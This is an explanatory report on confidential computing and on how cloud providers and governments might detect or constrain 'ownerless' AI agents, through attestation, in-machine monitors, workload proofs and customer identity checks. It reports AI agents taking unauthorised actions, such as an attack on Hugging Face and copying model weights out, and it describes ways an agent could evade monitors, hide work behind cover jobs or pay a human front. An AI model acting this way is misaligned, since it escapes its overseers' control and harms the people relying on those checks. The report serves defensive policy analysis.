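European privacy law gives companies a reason to choose providers that can't read their data. In July 2020 the EU's highest court struck down the main arrangement for sending personal data to the US, largely because of American surveillance powers. That November the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, published draft guidance on how companies could continue to transfer data. It published a second version, *Recommendations 01/2020* (2021), the following June.

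Byte Back's *Analyzing the EDPB's Draft Recommendations on Supplementary Measures* (2020) reports that the board thought contracts and internal rules alone would generally not prevent access by public authorities. Under the draft, companies could still send data to US recipients covered by Section 702, a foreign-surveillance law, if they added suitable technical measures.

Two of the draft's examples show where the board drew the line:

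- A company stores an encrypted backup abroad. The board considered this effective if, among other conditions, the company alone held the keys, or a trusted party in Europe or a country with adequate protection did. *Feedback to the EDPB regarding Recommendations 01/2020* (2020) quotes the wording.
- A company uses a cloud service that needs the data in readable form. According to JD Supra's *EDPB Adopts Measures on Post-Schrems II*, the board could find no measure that would make this transfer acceptable.

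Confidential computing falls between the two, because the chip abroad needs readable data but the provider doesn't. One respondent to the consultation asked the board to add an example about trusted execution environments. It isn't obvious how the draft's test would apply. With attested key release, the European company can run the key server, but the key is still sent to a chip in the other country. A regulator would have to decide whether the company has sole control of the key, and past successful attacks would be evidence that it doesn't.

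The issue became less pressing in 2023, when the European Commission accepted that US companies certified under a new framework offer adequate protection. But the court had struck down two earlier arrangements, so a cautious company might still prefer encryption to relying on the third.

A separate European law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), puts cloud hosts that can't read their tenants' data in a comfortable legal position. It covers companies that store or carry other people's information, including cloud hosts. Article 8, reproduced in Eduverse's *Liability exemptions and no general monitoring*, bars governments from imposing a general obligation on these companies to monitor that information or seek out signs of illegal activity. Article 6 shields a host from liability for illegal content it doesn't know about, provided it acts quickly once it finds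 out.

A law requiring every cloud provider to scan all its tenants for ownerless AI could well conflict with Article 8, but that article restricts only general duties. Article 7 covers investigations that providers start voluntarily, and Articles 9 and 10 cover official orders to act against illegal content or supply information. Authorities can also require a provider to end a particular infringement. An order to shut down one suspicious machine would therefore be much easier to defend than an order to search them all. The EU could also pass a new law that made an exception to Article 8. The Act does not give tenants a right to a machine that nobody can search.

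### A model, a patient record and a rented server

Inference, which means running a trained AI model on someone's input, can involve three parties who don't trust one another. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call them the model owner, the data owner and the service provider. The model owner wants to keep its weights secret, and the data owner wants the same for its prompts and the model's answers. The service provider wants to host the model while assuring the other two that it can't see the weights, prompts or answers.

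Suppose a hospital wants an AI company's model to summarise a patient record, and the model runs on a cloud provider's GPUs. In the paper's design, this could work as follows:

1. The AI company encrypts the weights and puts them in the provider's storage.
2. The provider starts a small loading program inside a trusted execution environment. The program holds no secrets, and all three parties can read its source code.
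3. The program sends an attestation report to the AI company's key server, receives the key and decrypts the weights.
4. The hospital's software checks the attestation too. It then encrypts the record so that only the loading program can open it.
5. The program runs the model, encrypts the summary and sends it back through the provider's server.

The AI company never sees the patient record, the hospital never sees the weights, and the provider handles only ciphertext. The paper also describes a simpler version in which the provider decrypts the prompts and passes them to the protected program. That version still protects the weights, but the hospital has to trust the provider with its record.

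All of this depends on the loading program, which handles both the weights and the record in readable form. If the AI company builds it, the hospital can't be sure that the finished program matches the published source code. The AI company would have the same doubt if the provider built it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical file. Each party can then build its own copy and compare the files.

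Confidential inference could also prevent the company behind a hosted model from reading prompts, which is the best existing way to detect an ownerless agent that uses the model. If the company adopted the version that hides prompts from it, neither it nor the cloud provider could read what the agent was planning.

The company could build a misuse check into the protected program, so that software examined the prompts without an employee reading them. That would require relaxing the paper's design, which forbids the program from doing anything with prompts that inference doesn't strictly require. OpenAI has said that it eventually wants to encrypt ChatGPT messages so that even OpenAI can't read them, while automated systems look for serious misuse and refer a few cases to human reviewers. Users would have to trust OpenAI to allow referrals for only a few reasons.

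### Private Cloud Compute

Apple already runs a large service of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, which it announced in 2024 to handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. Apple keeps a public log containing a measurement of every software version the service uses, and a user's device sends its encrypted request only to a server whose attestation matches an entry in that log.

Other companies run relays that remove the user's internet address before the request reaches Apple, so an attacker who had broken into one server could read the requests that arrived there but couldn't steer a chosen person's requests to it. Apple also takes X-ray and optical scans of its circuit boards during manufacturing and compares them with reference images, to guard against the kind of tampering that AMD and Intel leave out of their threat models.

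Apple provides the service, designs the chips, and is in effect the model owner. A user who distrusts Apple therefore has fewer independent parties to rely on than the hospital in the earlier example. Researchers can examine parts of the source code and test the software in a virtual environment, but in late 2025 they couldn't rebuild all of the software and confirm that it matched what the servers ran.

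Meta's similar service for WhatsApp had the same gap. The security company Trail of Bits reviewed the service and rated the gap as high severity because a tiny change to one program could create a backdoor. It also found that old attestation reports could be reused, which Meta has since fixed. Even a well-built service can leak data through side channels. The TDXRay attack, published in 2026, reconstructed users' prompts from encrypted Intel machines by monitoring how the software that splits text into pieces used the processor's cache.

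Even so, these services make it much harder for a company to casually read its users' requests or hand over a large archive of them. This substantially benefits people who ask a chatbot about their health or marriage.

### Stolen weights as a source of ownerless AI

A thief who copies a company's secret weights can run the model without the company's monitoring, then lose control of it or abandon it. Confidential computing can hide the resulting ownerless system on a rented machine, but it might also have prevented the theft.

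RAND has defined five security levels for model weights, the top two of which are meant to withstand leading cyber groups and the most capable governments. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing at those two levels, where available. RAND's conditions include protection against physical attack, which today's AMD and Intel server processors don't offer by themselves.

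The protection covers some ways of stealing weights and leaves others open:

| How the weights get out | Does confidential computing stop it? |
|---|---|
| A cloud administrator reads them from the server's memory | Yes, unless the administrator can break the protection |
| An intruder copies the encrypted file from storage | Yes, for as long as the key stays secret |
| The cloud provider runs the key server and misuses it | No |
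| A recruited employee is allowed to decrypt them, or to edit the rules for releasing the key | No |
| Someone finds an unencrypted backup or a copy left over from training | No |
| An attacker exploits a bug in the loading program | No |
| An AI system copies them using access that the company gave it | No |

An employee may need only a few steps to get the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over the model owner's administrator account at AWS, finds the encrypted weights in storage, and adds a rule giving himself permission to decrypt them. An attacker could also exploit retired software. If the key server still trusts an old version of the loading program with a known flaw, the attacker can run that version to fetch the key.

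The strictest option is to seal the key so that even the model's owner can't decrypt the weights elsewhere. According to the paper, RAND's top two levels effectively require this, although it is difficult to engineer. A company can also keep the key server offline until it needs to load the model, and log every use of the key.

The most relevant gap here is an AI system misusing its own access, because this could produce an ownerless system without a human thief. If a company employs an AI agent as an engineer and lets it open the training storage, the agent can copy the weights as a human engineer could. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face show that AI systems can take serious actions nobody authorised. Encrypting their machines against the host would not have stopped them, because they carried out the attack through programs they were allowed to run. Gekker and colleagues list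 a separate project on preventing an AI system from copying itself out.

How much theft prevention matters also depends on how many ownerless systems would run stolen models, since anyone can download an open model without stealing it. Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of ownerless systems ran stolen weights and confidential computing prevented half of those thefts. It would then prevent a tenth of ownerless systems, while the other nine-tenths could still use it to hide. The prevented systems might be unusually dangerous, though, because companies tend to keep their most capable models secret.

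Society can accept one effect without the other because they occur on different machines. An AI company can encrypt the servers that hold its weights even if cloud providers offer confidential GPUs only to tenants whose identity they have checked.

### Where the 2026 agenda ranks it

Gekker and colleagues rank confidential computing fourth in importance among the AI security projects they considered, behind a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI, sharing threat intelligence with AI companies, and rules for what AI agents may do.

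The ranking started with five interviews and a list of about 60 possible projects. Fourteen experts from industry, government and civil society then met at a workshop, added ideas and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. The organisers converted the ratings to a much more uneven scale before averaging them:

| Expert's rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value in the average | −10 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 |

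Confidential computing scored 42.73 and ranked fourth. Eleven experts would produce that score if four of them gave it a 5 and seven gave it a 4, since (4 × 100 + 7 × 10) ÷ 11 = 42.73. If one of those four had given it a 4 instead, the score would have dropped to 34.55 and the project would have ranked tenth, so its exact rank means little. The experts' agreement is more informative, because their original ratings varied less for confidential computing than for any of the other 19 projects in the published table.

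The same table puts it last for cost-effectiveness, with a score of 0.02. The formula was:

cost-effectiveness = importance ÷ (effort × (existing efforts + 1))

Seven other experts estimated how much work each project would take, and researchers counted the groups already working on it. A project scores badly if it is difficult or if that count is high, so a low score suggests that one more project would add little for the work involved. It doesn't show that the technology is poor value for the companies that use it.

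The experts were also rating the protection of AI companies' weights, code and data, which is a narrower question than whether every cloud tenant should be able to shut out its provider. Three of the agenda's authors work for Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, so the agenda and the design paper with Anthropic are not fully independent endorsements. Among the barriers to adoption, the agenda lists uncertainty about how defenders should respond to a security incident when they can't look inside the protected environment.

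### The comparison with encrypted messages

Police and governments have argued for decades that companies should keep a way to read encrypted messages when a court approves, known as exceptional access. Most cryptographers reply that nobody can build access that only the police can use. A stolen master key would expose everyone's messages, and criminals would switch to software without such access.

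Much of that reply also applies to the cloud. A backdoor into every confidential machine would be just as dangerous if attackers gained access to it. An ownerless system could also move to a host that hadn't installed the backdoor, although it might have fewer hosts to choose from than a criminal has messaging apps.

The comparison fails because a cloud provider can do more than a messaging company without reading anything. A messaging company can close an account, but delivered messages stay on people's phones, and the senders can switch to another app. Police usually want the messages as evidence, which closing the account doesn't give them. A cloud provider can stop the suspect copy by turning off the machine it runs on. In an emergency, the urgent need is often to stop the system, so the argument for a backdoor is weaker for cloud computing than for messaging.

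The comparison with messages also fails in a way that hurts defenders. Investigators can often read a message by seizing a phone or persuading the sender or recipient to cooperate. An ownerless system with a sealed key has no such person to approach, so if the provider can't read the machine, there may be no other way to get its contents.

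## Attestation and identity checks in place of inspection

A provider that can't read a machine could require attestation and an identity check before renting it out. These can supply evidence about the software and the customer without exposing the machine's memory.

### Approved images

A provider could start confidential machines only from approved images (the software packages they boot from). It would keep a list of acceptable measurements and refuse to start anything that doesn't match. It can enforce part of this rule without attestation, because it loads the first boot files itself and can read them. For software that loads later, it needs a report from the machine. A valid report proves that the approved software started on a genuine chip.

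Microsoft publishes a list of this kind for one of its own services. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes how Azure runs a language model in a confidential virtual machine under a policy that anyone can check. The policy lists the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and its standing instructions. This lets customers check on Microsoft, but a provider worried about ownerless AI would want to check on its customers.

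Suppose a provider approves an image containing an inference server, a program that loads a model and answers requests. The image includes no model, because tenants want to choose their own. To keep the hashes simple, let "hello" stand for the image again. Let "abc" stand for the weights of an approved model that summarises medical notes, and "test" for the weights of a model trained to write phishing messages.

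| Moment | Launch measurement | Hash of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| The machine has just started | 2cf24dba… | None loaded |
| It has loaded the medical model | 2cf24dba… | ba7816bf… |
| It has loaded the phishing model instead | 2cf24dba… | 9f86d081… |

The launch measurement never changes. If the provider requests a new report while the phishing model is running, every check passes, because nobody has altered the server, which is designed to load whatever weights the tenant selects.

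A stricter image could close this gap. The server could hash the weights before loading them and add the result to one of the registers that Intel's TDX provides for later measurements. The chip combines each addition with the register's old value:

R_new = H(R_old, H(weights))

H is a one-way hash function, so software can't remove an entry afterwards. The provider would see an unexpected value in the next report and could refuse service. This works only if the image stops the tenant from running any other program that could load weights without recording them.

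Even then, a measurement identifies the code but not its purpose. A clinic and an ownerless agent could both run GPT-OSS-120B on the approved server and have identical measurements, even if the clinic's instructions were to summarise patient records and the agent's were to find paid work, cover its rent and start new copies. The provider could also require approved instructions, as Azure's policy does, but an agent takes much of its direction from the emails and web pages it reads while running.

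The rule would be a small burden on tenants who want a standard service, but a serious one on those who write their own software and often rent a bare machine for that reason. Every security update changes the measurement, so each one would need a new review. If 2,000 tenants each updated their own image weekly and the provider spent ten minutes on each review, the reviews would take about 333 hours a week.

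### A monitor inside the machine

The provider could also put a monitoring program in the approved image. The monitor would read the machine's memory from inside and send out only facts the tenant and provider had agreed on, such as the hash of the model's weights. Because the measurement covers the monitor, an attestation report would prove to the provider that the agreed monitor was present at launch.

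A monitor inside each machine could restore some of the evidence that encryption removes by scanning the memory and reporting only a yes or no. In the earlier search of 100,000 tenants, the provider was left with about 1,018 suspects because it couldn't scan their memory. If the monitor's scan worked as well as that example assumed, the list would shrink to about 18, and nobody outside the machines would see their memory.

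The monitor would need protection from the software it watches, since a tenant normally controls its whole operating system and could stop or deceive an ordinary program. One solution is to run the monitor at SEV-SNP's top privilege level, with the tenant's operating system below it. As with Microsoft's paravisor, the tenant would have to trust whoever wrote the monitor, and would reasonably want to see its source code.

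Anyone with the source code can run the monitor privately and adjust a model until its scan no longer recognises the model. A capable AI system might do this too. An agent could also keep a harmless program on the monitored machine and do its real work on another.

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, consider automated monitoring of selected cloud customers. In one version, the software keeps and inspects logs only when a very precise classifier detects a particular misuse, such as work on a dangerous pathogen. A flag from the classifier and a spike in computing might justify reading selected logs, unless the activity fits the known business of a verified customer. The researchers think that monitoring tenants who run their own models on rented hardware might require advances in confidential computing. They also doubt that monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal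 or commercially viable, and say that nobody has studied its feasibility in depth. Chips already have the privilege levels that a monitor would need, but using one against ownerless AI is still only an idea.

### Proofs about a workload

*Governing Through the Cloud* proposed in 2024 that tenants use trusted execution environments to prove selected facts about their workloads while keeping everything else secret. A tenant might prove that it ran a certain safety test on a model, that the model got a certain score, or that its training didn't use a certain data set. The tenant could send the proof to the provider or directly to a regulator.

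Bicakci gives the example of a public agency that wants a language model to help score grant applications. The agency keeps the scoring rules secret so that applicants can't tailor their applications to the model, but applicants want evidence that the agency followed the rules it had declared.

1. The agency hashes the application as submitted. It then strips out hidden text that might carry instructions to the model, and hashes the cleaned version.
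2. A trusted execution environment starts with the model and the scoring rules, and the hardware measures both.
3. The model scores the cleaned application inside the protected environment.
4. Software there signs a record containing both hashes, the measurement, the time and the score.

An auditor can later confirm that the declared model and rules produced this score from this application. Bicakci stresses that the record doesn't show that the score was fair.

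A proof about one job also does not cover the jobs that a tenant leaves out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking declared work from showing that there is no undeclared work. An ownerless system could run a genuine image-analysis job as cover for undeclared work and prove every detail of the image-analysis job.

Defenders could compare the computing time a tenant's declared work took with the total time available. Suppose a tenant rents a GPU for 720 hours and proves that its image analysis took 500. The GPU may have been idle for the other 220 hours, or it may have been running an agent. Baker and colleagues suggest using power sensors to estimate total use, and re-running samples of the declared work on separate, physically secured chips.

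Their proposals are for thousands of chips running for months, and at that scale a small error could hide an agent. If a cluster has 4,000 GPUs and the estimate of total use is off by 1%, the work of 40 GPUs is unaccounted for, which is enough to run 40 copies of an agent that needs one GPU.

Much of this is still research:

| Method | Status |
|---|---|
| Report of what a machine booted | In commercial use |
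| Public list of approved models, software and instructions | In use at Microsoft, for its own service |
| Proof that a tenant ran a given test on a model | Software in development in 2024, not yet validated in production |
| Proof of which data trained a model | Early research, and one 2023 method requires showing the verifier sensitive data |
| Signed record of a grant score | Design published in 2026 |
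| Chips that log their own activity for confidential analysis | Some security features exist, but the full system doesn't |
| Zero-knowledge proof, which relies on mathematics instead of a trusted chip | Demonstrated for some neural networks, too slow for large language models |

Baker and colleagues expect that people could get around the chip-based methods until much more research is done. A stolen attestation key would undermine every method in the table except the zero-knowledge proof.

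An ownerless system has no reason to volunteer a proof, so there has to be a penalty for refusing. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear non-proliferation rules can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. A provider could similarly withhold confidential GPUs from tenants who provide no proof, although many lawful tenants would object to justifying their work.

### Revoking a chip's certificates

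A chip maker can revoke the certificate behind a chip's attestation reports, and verifiers that check for revocations then reject those reports. Revocation is meant for stolen attestation keys, but a government might also ask a maker to use it against a data centre that sheltered ownerless systems.

A revocation affects only tenants that have to prove something to another party. A hospital's key server would not release the disk key at the next restart, and an AI company's would not release the key to its model weights. A tenant that wants only secrecy would be unaffected, because memory encryption works without attestation.

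Ownerless copies that pass a disk key from one machine to the next would have reason to check that the next machine is genuine. Each copy sets its own rules and could ignore the revocation, but it would then risk sending the key to a fake machine set up by defenders.

Revocation also applies to a whole chip rather than a single tenant. If a server hosts 50 virtual machines and one is suspicious, revocation stops the other 49 from passing attestation too, and the suspect tenant can rent space on another server. A cooperative provider doesn't need revocation, because it can already shut down the suspicious virtual machine. An uncooperative provider would lose customers that rely on attestation, such as hospitals, but could still offer secrecy to tenants who never attest.

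A chip that needed permission to keep working would allow stronger control. Ansari describes a proposal to spread small security blocks across a chip, each tracking an allowance that falls with every authorised computation. Whoever issued the allowances could stop the chip by withholding new ones. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use less than 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100.

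No working prototype of such a mechanism exists. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that the chips would then take another four years to become widespread. The power to switch off other people's computers could also be abused. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of a verification tool that can also enforce rules.

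### Checking who the customer is

A provider can check a customer's identity without seeing what the machine is running. It would verify each customer before renting out a confidential GPU, as a bank does before opening an account. The customer would supply documents showing its name, address and, for a company, its owners. These are evidence that a real person or company is behind the account. The check fails if the documents are forged or stolen, or if a verified customer rents the machine to someone else.

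*Governing Through the Cloud* considers such checks feasible for customers large enough to train frontier models, because few customers are that large. Providers could investigate them thoroughly, even commissioning intelligence reports on their owners, as some financial firms do for risky clients. No provider could afford to do that for everyone who rents one GPU, so an ownerless agent would likely face lighter checks that are easier to get past.

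The payment may not identify the customer either. In June 2026 US regulators proposed requiring companies that issue stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value, to check their customers' identities. According to the National Law Review's *FinCEN and Banking Agencies Propose Customer Identification Program Rule for Stablecoin Issuers*, the checks would cover people who deal directly with an issuer, but not everyone who holds its coins.

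In October the Treasury's financial crimes unit, FinCEN, withdrew a 2020 proposal on cryptocurrency wallets whose owners hold their own keys. According to the National Law Review's *FinCEN Withdraws Proposed Unhosted Wallet and CVC Mixing Rules*, the proposal would have required banks and money services businesses to verify identities for transactions above $10,000 and keep records of those above $3,000. Renting one GPU for 30 days costs $2,160 at an assumed price of $3 an hour, so a month's rent would have fallen below both thresholds.

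Even an imperfect identity check could slow copying. In the earlier growth model where copies are removed after 20 days, growth would stop if having to find a new identity for each copy increased the copying time from 10 days to 20. The provider would also have to limit how many machines one identity can rent, or a single stolen passport could cover many copies.

### A person who answers for the machine

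A check at sign-up shows who opened an account, but that person may later die or lose control of the machine. A provider could therefore require that a named person be responsible for the machine for as long as it runs.

US banks already follow a similar rule when a company opens an account. Since 2018 they have had to identify everyone who owns at least 25% of the company, and one person with significant responsibility for running it, according to Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026).

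In a cloud version of this rule, the tenant could name a manager who knows what the machine does and can change or stop it. Every 30 days, the provider would ask the manager to confirm that they are still in charge. If nobody replied, the provider could cut the machine's network connection and later turn it off.

This would work best against a system that its owner has abandoned. If the owner disappeared at a random moment, the next request for confirmation would come, on average, about 15 days later. The system could make copies in that time, but each copy would need its own named person.

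If a monthly confirmation took each tenant five minutes, 100,000 tenants would spend about 8,300 hours a month on confirmations. Applying the rule only to the 5% who use confidential machines, as in the earlier example, would reduce the total to about 417 hours.

An agent with money could pay someone to sign. That person might know nothing about the machine but could still pass most tests of control if the agent cooperated. However, defenders would have someone to question, and the signer would be taking a legal risk that many would refuse.

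Under FinCEN's November 2026 proposal, banks would not have to recheck who owns a company each time it opened another account. If cloud providers followed the same rule, an agent with one verified account could add machines without naming anyone new.

### The US proposal and the 2026 export rule

The US government has been trying to introduce identity checks for cloud customers since January 2021, when President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules requiring US infrastructure providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 extended the plan to foreign companies that resell US cloud services and added a requirement to report foreign customers who train large AI models, according to Arnold & Porter (2024).

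The Bureau of Industry and Security published the department's draft, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, in January 2024. The draft covered dedicated servers as well as virtual machines, according to DWT's *Commerce Department Proposes Cybersecurity/AI Reporting and "KYC" Requirements for Certain Cloud Providers*. It would also have let the government require providers to restrict foreign customers, or whole jurisdictions, with a pattern of using US cloud services for cyberattacks.

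The Commerce Department appears not to have issued a final rule by late 2026. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in an archive of AI laws and policies, lists the draft as not enacted. The revocation of Biden's order in January 2025 removed the basis for the AI training reports. The national emergency behind the identity checks runs until April 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026), so the department could still finalize those checks. Providers never had to follow the rule, so Ansari overstates its effect in writing that Biden's order "imposed" identity checks and set a working precedent.

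The draft might not have stopped an ownerless agent. Its requirement to report training runs wouldn't have applied to a system that uses an already trained model. Its full identity checks covered only foreign customers, so an agent could have tried to avoid them by claiming to be American. Whether that worked would have depended largely on how providers tested the claim.

Another rule, under export law, took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule narrows that position. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre will provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China, Macau or countries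 under a US arms embargo.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the bureau's measure of computing power. One H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s.

Suppliers have to ask about a data centre's customers. If the centre won't answer, the bureau presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. The rule also covers restricted companies that rent through intermediaries, so operators may have to learn who their customers' customers are and how those end customers use the computing power, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026).

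The rule may face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the bureau has the authority for all of the rule, since the bureau had supported a bill to expand its powers over remote access that Congress hasn't passed.

This is the rule in force that most resembles the 2024 draft, which appears to have been abandoned, and it applies to data centres in other countries. It still would not cover an ownerless agent on one GPU, because one GPU is far below the threshold and the agent has no headquarters. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader system with identity checks on buyers of computing power and a global registry of chips, but it has not been implemented.

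### Objections to identity checks

Much of the opposition to the 2024 draft concerned its breadth. In *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, Slack, Duffy and colleagues warned that it could impose bank-style duties on proxy services and on services that look up domain names. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, expected it to harm users' privacy and a wide range of businesses.

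A rule limited to confidential GPUs would avoid most of this, because ordinary websites don't need them. But if the threshold were one GPU, the rule would still cover start-ups and students.

ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) supports the goal of keeping foreign attackers off US clouds but calls the proposed checks ineffective. A determined attacker can steal an identity or use another country's provider. However, a check that only delays a self-copying system could still be valuable.

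The privacy objection is harder to answer. *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*, from the digital rights group CDT, says that providers would have had to demand documents from American users to establish that they weren't foreign. Providers would also have had to store foreign users' payment details and the internet address and time of every login for long periods, which CDT thinks could conflict with European privacy law. CDT adds that the draft's AI training reports would have required providers to disclose customer details that US law protects unless the government has a subpoena or similar legal order.

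A narrower rule could answer much of this objection. The provider could check a document, keep only the result and a way to contact the customer, and disclose them only in response to a legal demand. CDT itself asked for limits on collection and storage. A dissident who needs both an encrypted machine and an anonymous account would still lose much more than a hospital, because the hospital's provider already knows its name and still couldn't read its patients' records.

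### The options compared

| Option | Cost to lawful tenants | Effect on an ownerless workload | Dependence on every provider taking part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved images | High for tenants with their own software | Small, because it can run approved software | High |
| Monitor inside the machine | They must trust a program that can read everything | Possibly large, until it learns to evade the monitor | High |
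| Proofs about a workload | Engineering work and some disclosure | Small, unless the proofs are compulsory and cover all the computing | High |
| Certificate revocation | High for tenants on the same chips who use attestation | Almost none if it wants only secrecy | Low, because the chip maker acts alone |
| Customer identification | Documents, delay and loss of anonymity | Moderate, mainly by slowing copying | High |
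| Named person who confirms regularly | A few minutes a month and loss of anonymity | Large if its owner has abandoned it, smaller if it can pay a front | High |

A provider could reduce the drawbacks by letting tenants choose between identity checks and software restrictions. Verified customers could run any software on confidential GPUs, while anonymous customers could use only approved images that restrict which outside services the machine can contact. A research laboratory could still run its own software, and a dissident could still use a private chatbot anonymously. An ownerless agent would have to obtain an identity or use a machine on which it could do little.

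The agent could also go to a provider without such rules. Suppose there are 100,000 confidential GPUs in the world, and the providers that operate 90% of them check their customers. The remaining 10,000 might be too scattered to train a frontier model in secret, but they could run 10,000 copies of an agent that needs only one GPU.

Governments could reach many of the remaining hosts through chipmakers. Few companies make confidential GPUs, so a law could forbid them to supply any host that doesn't check its customers. The November 2026 rule already works through suppliers, for a different purpose, and covers some data centres that had their chips before it took effect. Chips that have passed through several owners would be harder to reach.
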